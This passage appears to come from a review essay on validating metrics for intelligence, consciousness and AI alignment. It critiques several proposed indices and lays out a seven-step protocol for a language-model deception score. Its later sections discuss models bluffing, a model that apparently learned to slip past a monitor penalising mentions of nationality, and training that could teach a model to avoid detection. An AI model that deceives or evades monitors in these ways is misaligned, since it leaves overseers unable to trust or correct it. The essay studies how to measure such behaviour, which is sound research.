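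The multiplication program's success depends on a similar choice. Longer numbers need more workspace, which Choi leaves out of C. He reasonably argues that a person multiplying with pencil and paper follows the same rules as one working without them. Computer scientists also describe a machine separately from its memory tape. But if C included room for both numbers and their product, the program's score would level off at about 0.5 and never pass.

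Choi does discuss one problem with C. Storing a neural network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its score, although the network may give almost the same answers. This can also change how networks rank. For example, two networks might have the same outputs, but one has 1 billion 32-bit weights and the other has 1.5 billion 16-bit weights. The first takes up 32 billion bits and the second 24 billion, so the second scores higher. Converting the first network's weights to 16 bits reduces its size to 16 billion bits, and it then scores higher than the second.

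Choi compares this to physics, where separate theories describe quarks, nuclei and atoms, each with its own quantities. He argues that the score is meaningful once someone has chosen a level of description, and that doubling the score doesn't change whether it grows without limit. This is a good answer for two networks, because engineers can agree on a format. Comparing a network with a brain would require a rule for converting weights into synapses, and Choi doesn't give one.

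The score can also fall as a person improves. Choi accepts that memorising the multiplication table makes someone faster but lowers their density, because the stored answers lengthen the description without adding any outputs.

### What could refute the definition

Choi's evidence for the measure is that it matches intuitive judgements, placing rocks and rivers near zero and brains among the systems that know. He suggests measuring the density of many systems and comparing the results with people's judgements of intelligence, but leaves this to future work. Even a close match would show only that the formula reproduces those judgements.

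Choi names three findings that would count against his theory. The first is a system that passes although nobody would call it intelligent. He concedes that a source of truly random numbers "technically" passes, but excludes it because its outputs aren't correct answers to anything. Yet he also writes that the definition doesn't refer to correctness, and that a system with wrong outputs may be intelligent but badly calibrated. The second is a lookup table that everyone would call intelligent, which he considers physically impossible for any subject without limits. The third is a kind of intelligence that needs a working memory nobody could move outside the system.

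Another objection is that Choi has only redefined the word "intelligence". He answers that if intelligence is a natural kind, density measures it, and if it isn't, density still measures a real physical quantity. The second claim may be true, but density could measure something real and useful without measuring intelligence.

Choi sets no numerical cut-off that he could apply to the wrong population. In his view, universal intelligence measures how well a system can find or adapt a method for each new environment, while density describes a method the system already has, so he doesn't treat them as rival measures that ought to agree.

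### A battery of tests with no results yet

Niazi's *Beyond mimicry* (January 2026) proposes the Machine Perturbational Complexity and Agency Battery (mPCAB), a set of tests for comparing computers, brain-like chips and living neural tissue. The first test adapts the perturbational complexity index to all three. Instead of using a magnetic pulse, researchers might randomly change some attention weights in a language model, send a pulse of current into a chip, or stimulate a brain organoid (a small piece of lab-grown neural tissue) with electrodes.

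The other tests check whether information spreads through the whole system, whether the system keeps to its values when it would benefit from breaking them, and whether it can repair a plan that goes wrong.

Niazi writes in the abstract that pilot studies show that the battery is feasible and that its metrics are comparable across substrates. But the section on those studies contains only plans and success criteria, with no scores. Niazi later schedules the validation of cross-substrate comparisons for three to five years ahead, and acknowledges that nobody has validated the weights for combining the tests or the thresholds for classifying systems.

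Some of the eight questions can't be answered without data, but the one about arbitrary choices already applies. Niazi calls for standardised strengths but doesn't explain how to match a change to attention weights with a pulse of current, which have no common unit. The paper also allows the complexity measure to vary with the substrate. Two laboratories could therefore follow it and rank the same chip and organoid differently.

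It is also unclear what the battery measures. In the limitations section, Niazi expands the battery's name differently and lists metrics, such as prediction error and sensitivity to counterfactuals, that aren't among the tests described earlier.

One merit of the plans is that the first pilot study could fail, because it requires complexity scores to rank tasks consistently on all three kinds of hardware. Success would show that the score rises with task difficulty on each kind, though equal scores could still mean different things in a chip and an organoid. Niazi also foresees that a system might pass the test of values by learning the test cases, and recommends testing it on moral dilemmas it hasn't seen.

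A further problem is that Niazi would treat high, organised complexity as clear evidence of processing related to consciousness. In *On the Conflation of Consciousness and Cognitive Complexity*, Schleisman and Levin question the assumption that consciousness emerges from complex matter, an assumption that makes this inference attractive.

### An index that depends on its units

Escolà-Gascón, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the brain*, did compute their metric, the Attribution Consciousness Index, though only in simulations. They ran a model of a resting human brain 500 times and averaged the activity of 15 of its 76 regions into a single signal. The index is

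Φ / (κ × range).

Here Φ is the total distance the signal travels up and down, κ is the total change in its slope, and the range is the difference between its highest and lowest values. This Φ is not the phi of integrated information theory. A signal scores high if it moves a lot without abrupt changes of speed or direction.

The researchers interpret the result as odds. A score of 10 would mean odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent, that the system can support consciousness. But to calculate such odds, they would need to know how often each score occurs in conscious and in unconscious brains, and they did not simulate sleep, anaesthesia or coma. An index with a cut-off needs an unconscious alternative just as much as a theory of consciousness does, and *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* reports that there seems to be a consensus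 that theories need one.

The cut-off of 10 doesn't even suit the simulated brains in the study. Their average score was 3.4, and based on the curve the researchers fitted to the scores, only about one in 20 would exceed 10. The cut-off would therefore have a sensitivity of about 5 per cent as a test for the state these simulations represent.

The score also depends on the units. Measuring time in microseconds instead of milliseconds multiplies it by 1,000, which would raise the average from 3.4 to 3,400 and the supposed probability from 77 to 99.97 per cent. Φ and κ both grow in proportion to the signal's strength, so their ratio doesn't depend on it. Escolà-Gascón and colleagues divide by the range to stop signal strength from affecting the score, but this division creates the effect, so halving a signal's strength doubles its score.

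A pendulum can therefore pass the test. One that swings 1 cm to each side and takes two seconds to return scores about 16 when measured in metres and seconds, which is above the cut-off. The same pendulum scores 0.16 when measured in centimetres and seconds.

The researchers also applied the index to an artificial network of 27 units designed to imitate processes in the brain. They report that the network's scores predicted 38.4 per cent of the variance in the simulated brain's scores. To get this figure, they paired runs of the two systems that had similar entropy, a measure of disorder they had already found was related to the index. This pairing alone could produce some agreement, and neither system provides ground truth about consciousness.

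Escolà-Gascón and colleagues imagine that a high score could one day count in favor of keeping a coma patient on life support, but they call clinical use "premature and speculative". In the conclusion, they say their results are "not speculative". The calculations are real, but they describe the shape of simulated signals, and the link to consciousness is still a proposal.

### False alarms

Early thermometry would have shown most of the same warning signs. A water thermometer would show a bath at 4 °C as colder than melting ice, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, the type of glass affected readings, and people first checked them by touch. Wedgwood's clay scale went beyond the range of any trusted thermometer. Before Thomson, there was no definition of temperature independent of a particular material to compare readings with.

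That makes six of the eight signs. An eighteenth-century critic who rejected every metric with a warning sign would have given up on measuring temperature, which turned out to be possible.

The other two signs were absent. Experiments could count against a thermometer, as Regnault's did, and when water performed poorly, De Luc chose another fluid instead of explaining the result away. These two signs may therefore be the more serious ones, although one success is too little evidence to be sure.

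The list of signs has the weakness described in its own fourth question. It was calibrated mostly on metrics already in difficulty, with temperature as the only clear success. Nobody knows what share of sound metrics it would clear, and a new metric may show several signs simply because it is new.

A warning sign is therefore a reason to ask for evidence, and that evidence may turn out to be good. Choi could publish one rule for counting outputs and description length and apply it to gates, programs and brains alike. Niazi could run the pilot studies. The Attribution Consciousness Index has a different kind of fault. Its probability depends on whether someone measures time in milliseconds or microseconds, and no valid probability can depend on that. More data won't fix this, so the formula would have to change first.

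## What validation a metric for AI alignment across substrates would need

Without ground truth, researchers can't count a test's errors, so they can't calculate its sensitivity or specificity directly. They face this problem when they test for consciousness in an octopus or a hidden goal in a language model.

Comparing people's conscious and unconscious responses fills only part of the gap. In one common experiment, a tone sounds and, after a short delay, a puff of air hits the eye. People seem to learn the connection only if they consciously hear the tone, so some researchers treat this kind of learning as a sign of consciousness. Browning and Veit object that such experiments compare two processes within a conscious being, and that a machine with no consciousness might learn the connection in some other way. They compare this to looking for signs of life by studying how living animals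 differ from dead ones. Dead animals decompose, but the absence of decomposition isn't a sign of life, because rocks don't decompose either.

### Three strategies without ground truth

Bayne and colleagues describe three strategies for validating a test of consciousness when there is no ground truth. One is to show that the test is a variant of one people already accept. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, so they have reason to accept a test that asks the patient to imagine playing tennis. But this supports the new test only where the old one is valid, and following commands is poor evidence of consciousness in a chatbot. The strategy also assumes that following commands is good evidence of consciousness in patients.

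Another strategy relies on a theory, as the perturbational complexity index first relied on integrated information theory. Choosing the theory is difficult. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) cites a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and a survey in which only 15 per cent of experiments challenged a theory. Theories based on human adults may also not cover other systems. For example, global workspace theory doesn't yet explain what would count as a workspace in a machine. The strategy is also circular, because researchers need tests to check what a theory predicts about unfamiliar systems, and they need the theory to justify the tests.

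Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, doubts that any theory will cover every case. He cites experiments in which people repeat meaningless sounds while searching a picture. Both activities seem conscious, yet they interfere with each other, which he considers hard to explain if every experience is a single integrated whole. A supporter of integrated information theory could answer that interference shows the two activities affect each other. Ludwig's proposal, which doesn't depend on this example, is to keep many theories and use each to identify signs of consciousness that hold for a limited range of systems.

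Bayne and colleagues favour a strategy that treats consciousness as a natural kind, a group whose members share an underlying nature, as samples of copper do. Researchers start with healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and find out which tests agree with those reports and with each other. They then give the tests to a neighbouring group, such as infants or sedated adults, and add new tests suited to it. If three of four original tests still agree and the fourth doesn't, researchers lower their confidence in the fourth for the new group, and perhaps for healthy adults too. At each step, they revise the theory and the tests in light of each other, as happened in thermometry.

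In The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots*, Bayne discusses a test in which a person hears the tone sequence AAAB several times and then AAAA, which breaks the pattern. The brain seems to react to this change only if the person is conscious. Newborns' brains also react, and Bayne has used this as evidence that infants are conscious. But he accepts that the reaction might not mean the same thing in an infant as in an adult, and he thinks it would be little or no evidence of consciousness in an AI system, since a few lines of code could detect the broken pattern.

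Critics object that this strategy starts with people and so may miss forms of consciousness that work differently. Bayne and colleagues reply that there is no evidence yet of several underlying kinds of consciousness, and that measures of brain complexity have predicted consciousness well in sleep, anaesthesia and coma. That success is encouraging, but it comes entirely from human brains, so it supports extending the measures only to the systems most like humans.

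It is also unclear which systems researchers should test next. A newborn baby is closer to a human adult than an octopus is by evolutionary descent, but some measures of mental ability would reverse the order. A language model resembles an adult in conversation but differs greatly in almost every other respect. The order matters because researchers rely on results from closer groups to interpret those from more distant ones. Bayne and colleagues hope that research will eventually settle how to measure this distance, but for now any order is partly a guess.

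Some alignment metrics are easier to validate than consciousness metrics because engineers can build test systems with a known amount of the property being measured. For example, they can build a program that bluffs in 30 per cent of its games, but nobody knows how to build a system with a chosen amount of consciousness.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists also study properties for which no single measurement is definitive. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explain how to combine several imperfect measurements in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In their example, students who score high on a questionnaire also tend to have sweatier palms when told they have failed an exam. The questionnaire may measure anxiety or how much students care about academic success.

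Further results help to decide between these explanations. The scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking. Anxiety would explain both correlations. Ambition is a less likely explanation because the scores have almost no correlation with students' career aims or social class.

Campbell and Fiske turned this reasoning into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Researchers measure at least two properties, each with at least two methods. They have convergent evidence when different methods of measuring the same property agree. They have discriminant evidence when measures of different properties correlate more weakly, especially if those measures share a method.

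Suppose researchers measure goal-directedness and general ability in a group of AI agents. They measure each property twice, once by watching the agents' behaviour and once by reading their internal activity. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Measures compared | Sound metrics | Scores that mostly reflect the method | One property with two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same property, different methods | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
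| Different properties, same method | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Different properties, different methods | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Scores can depend more on how researchers measure than on what they are trying to measure. Campbell and Fiske found this pattern in a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Classmates may have given children they liked high marks for everything.

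In the last column, the two methods agree well, but the supposed measure of goal-directedness can't be told apart from a measure of ability. A 1930s test of "social intelligence" failed for this reason, since its parts correlated no better with one another than with parts of an ordinary mental test.

AI benchmarks have similar faults. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often gave quite different rankings, while benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as two benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases, the format of the questions affected the rankings more than the concept being tested. The rankings from BBQ-accuracy, a measure of bias, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those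 from other measures of bias. Developers often report BBQ-accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a model could appear less biased just because it reasons better.

These correlations don't show which benchmark, if either, is flawed. Two safety benchmarks may disagree because one is flawed, or because they define safety in different but equally sensible ways. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a weak correlation as a reason to examine the benchmarks more closely.

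If a metric covers several substrates, its correlations should also hold within each kind of system. Mixing language models with thermostats could produce a strong correlation between unrelated measures, as mixing children of different ages does.

### A protocol for a deception score

Suppose a team proposes a deception score for language models, game-playing programs and people. The score is supposed to equal the percentage of opportunities in which a system tries to make someone believe something false. The team could test the score in seven steps.

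| Step | Result that would fail the score |
|---|---|
| Fix the construct and reference frame in advance | An equally reasonable frame reverses the ranking |
| Score systems with a known amount of deception | Scores don't rise with the known amount, or the same score means different amounts in different kinds of system |
| Remove the reason to deceive | The deception stops but the score stays high |
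| Add honest systems that resemble deceptive ones | They score as high as the deceptive systems |
| Predict behaviour in new situations | A simpler measure predicts it equally well |
| Test a kind of system that played no part in development | The ranking or the cut-off no longer holds |
| Train systems to lower their scores | Scores fall but deception doesn't |

A team has to choose the frame before seeing the data because the choice can determine the result. Suppose two AI agents each send 1,000 messages over ten tasks. Agent A tells one lie in every task, and agent B tells 20 lies in a single task. B is twice as deceptive as A if the frame treats each message as an opportunity to deceive, but A is ten times as deceptive as B if it treats each task as one. A team that chose after seeing the data could therefore put either agent first. Unless the purpose of the score gives a reason to prefer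 one frame, the team can't use the score to rank these two agents.

Simple games are the best source of systems with a known amount of deception. A player sees a card and sends an opponent a message about it, and engineers decide when bluffing benefits the player. They could train programs to bluff in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of rounds. They could also have language models and paid human participants play by the same rules. In each case the record would include the card, the message and what the player stood to gain.

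Suppose the programs score 10, 30 and 50, but language models that bluff equally often score 30, 50 and 70. The score ranks systems correctly within each kind, but a program that scores 50 bluffs in 50 per cent of its rounds, while a language model with the same score bluffs in 30 per cent. The score would lack measurement invariance, so the team couldn't use it to compare the two kinds.

Outside games, engineers may find it hard to label even a system they trained themselves. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or just acquired a habit of harsher wording. Engineers can't tell which from knowing what behaviour they rewarded. The team should therefore report results from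 games separately from results for models trained to deceive.

Removing the reason to deceive can help distinguish strategic deception from habit. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. In the card game, the team could tell a player that the opponent has already seen the card. A strategic player would stop bluffing, and its score should fall close to zero. A player that kept sending false messages was probably acting out of habit, so a valid score would have been low from the start. Rewording the instructions without changing what the player can gain should not change the score.

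The honest controls should resemble deceivers in every way except intention. They could include a model that writes a villain's lines for a play, one that sincerely repeats a common myth, and one that breaks a formatting rule but tells the truth. Several earlier deception probes would have failed a test with these controls because they responded to a model disobeying instructions.

For the prediction step, the team could write down which of 20 models will hide a mistake when they report on a long task, and then run the task. The simpler measure might be how often each model has made false statements before. Models' descriptions of themselves would probably be a poor guide. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares such descriptions with ratings of 2,500 responses and reports that the two diverge. Predicting something new matters because,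 as Cronbach and Meehl argue, people use tests to forecast behaviour in situations nobody has studied. A score that only matches the behaviour used to develop it can't make such forecasts.

The team should then apply the metric, without changing its formula or cut-off, to a new kind of system, such as a robot controlled by a different type of program. This test would need many examples. If the metric raises no false alarms on 20 honest robots, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If it raises none on 300, that limit falls to 1 per cent. Even then, success with these robots wouldn't guarantee success with the next kind of system.

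Some measurements may not be possible in the new kind of system. For example, a person has no activations of the sort that a probe reads in a language model. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for signs of consciousness and recommends that a sign nobody can measure in a system should count neither for nor against consciousness in that system. Under this rule, a deception score based entirely on activations would provide no evidence about people, and the team would have to withdraw its claim that the score covers them.

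The last step is necessary because developers will want low scores. The team could train copies of a deceptive model to reduce their scores, then have them play the card game again. If the score drops from 40 to 5 while the model still bluffs in 40 per cent of rounds, training has taught it to avoid detection. If the score and the bluffing rate fall together, this shows only that the metric withstands the methods and the amount of training that the team tried. The team would need to repeat this step when developers adopt stronger methods.

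A score that passed all seven steps would be far better supported than any metric in the earlier sections. But Smith and colleagues argue that there are not yet any clear examples of the strategic deception they worry about most, in which an advanced system misleads its developers to protect its own goals. A score that works in card games is more likely to detect such deception, though a score of zero wouldn't rule it out.

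### Several tests instead of one

A team could instead report a battery of separate scores, such as one for false statements and one for misleading true ones. This has the same advantage as a profile of agency, because a good result on one test can't hide a bad result on another. But a company still has to combine the scores to decide whether to release a model. One rule is to hold back any model that fails a single test. If an honest model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has a 40 per cent chance of being held back. Allowing one failure reduces that chance to about 9 per cent, but then a model can be released with a serious fault that only one test detects.

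*Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026), presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, proposes a battery that combines a system's answers to questions, evidence about its internal mechanisms, tests that disturb it, and a check on whether human judges respond to a humanlike style. Without the check on human judges, the battery gives no overall credence (degree of belief) that the system is conscious.

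Hughes and Nguyen tried two of the four parts on GPT-5.2 Pro. For each of three questions, they took the average score for five wordings and subtracted a penalty for differences between wordings. The overall score was 0.80 out of 1, and telling the model to play a fully conscious being hardly changed it. The tests that disturbed the model went much worse. For example, Hughes and Nguyen predicted that the model's description of itself would stay stable when a prompt exaggerated or played down its nature. None of their four predictions came true, and three failed badly enough to count as reversals.

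Using several kinds of evidence helped here, because the questions alone would have given a misleadingly good impression. Withholding an overall credence was also right. But the three questions are weak evidence even of what they are meant to measure, because the scoring rewards specific, cautious and coherent answers, which a capable model can give on almost any subject. GPT-5.2 Pro also marked its own answers.

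The battery's numerical settings need evidence too. The battery assigns an average credence of 0.2 before there is any evidence about a system. Hughes and Nguyen label credences from 0.1 to 0.3 "weak evidence" and recommend closer monitoring for systems in that range. An untested system could therefore start in that range.

### Where the weights come from

Chandaria and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that each considers essential:

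- behaviour
- computation
- physical cause and effect inside the system
- the self-maintenance of a living body
- the body's interaction with its surroundings

They then use 37 signs to estimate the probability that a system has what theories at each level require. The overall credence is

sum over the five levels of (weight of the level × probability at that level).

A level's weight is how strongly someone believes that consciousness depends on it. Chandaria and colleagues illustrate the formula with two readings of current language models. An optimist accepts that the models show most of the signs in behaviour and computation but almost none at the other levels. A sceptic accepts only that they can pass conversational tests. A fly has the opposite profile to the one the optimist gives the models, with most of its signs at the last two levels.

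| Weights | Fly | Language model, optimist | Language model, sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.913 | 0.397 | 0.005 |
| 40% each on behaviour and computation | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.009 |
| 40% each on self-maintenance and interaction | 0.976 | 0.099 | 0.001 |

The optimist's credence changes by a factor of eight although the evidence stays the same. The formula gives the optimist's figures if the probability is about 0.99 for behaviour and computation and close to zero for the other three levels. Equal weights put 0.4 of the total on those two levels, and 0.4 × 0.99 is about 0.40. Raising their share to 0.8 gives about 0.79. The overall credence then reflects little more than how much someone already believed that behaviour and computation matter.

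Chandaria and colleagues say that the range from below 0.01 to about 0.8 reflects different assumptions and is not an established range for the probability that language models are conscious. They also assigned the fly's signs by hand, as an illustration. Their formula gives a healthy human a credence of 1 and a thermostat a credence of 0, whatever the weights. These results are reassuring about the calculation, but they were almost guaranteed because the researchers gave the human all 37 signs and the thermostat two. The results don't show that the signs track consciousness in unfamiliar systems.

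Adding more signs doesn't necessarily help, because they may not be independent. Suppose we start with a 1 per cent credence that a system is conscious and find ten signs, each three times as likely in a conscious system as in an unconscious one. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the credence rises to 99.8 per cent. If all ten result from a single feature, such as training on human conversation, they count as one sign and the credence rises to only 3 per cent. Chandaria and colleagues' model treats signs at the same level as independent once it is settled whether the system has what that level requires. Browning and Veit warn that most current signs of consciousness rest on the same doubtful assumption about human experiments, so their agreement adds little. Hughes and Nguyen reduce the weight of overlapping evidence, but someone has to choose how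 much to reduce it.

Combining signs of consciousness therefore turns much of the original problem into one of how to weight each sign. This is still useful, because people can see whether they disagree about what a system does or about which of its features matter. Research on language models' internal mechanisms could reduce the disagreement between the optimist and the sceptic, but it wouldn't establish which level either of them should favour.

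Weights for a deception battery are easier to check. A team could choose them using half of the systems that played the card game, then test them on the other half, and then on a new kind of system. If the weights worked only for the first half, the team would have to reject them. Researchers can't do the same for consciousness in machines, because they have no ground truth.
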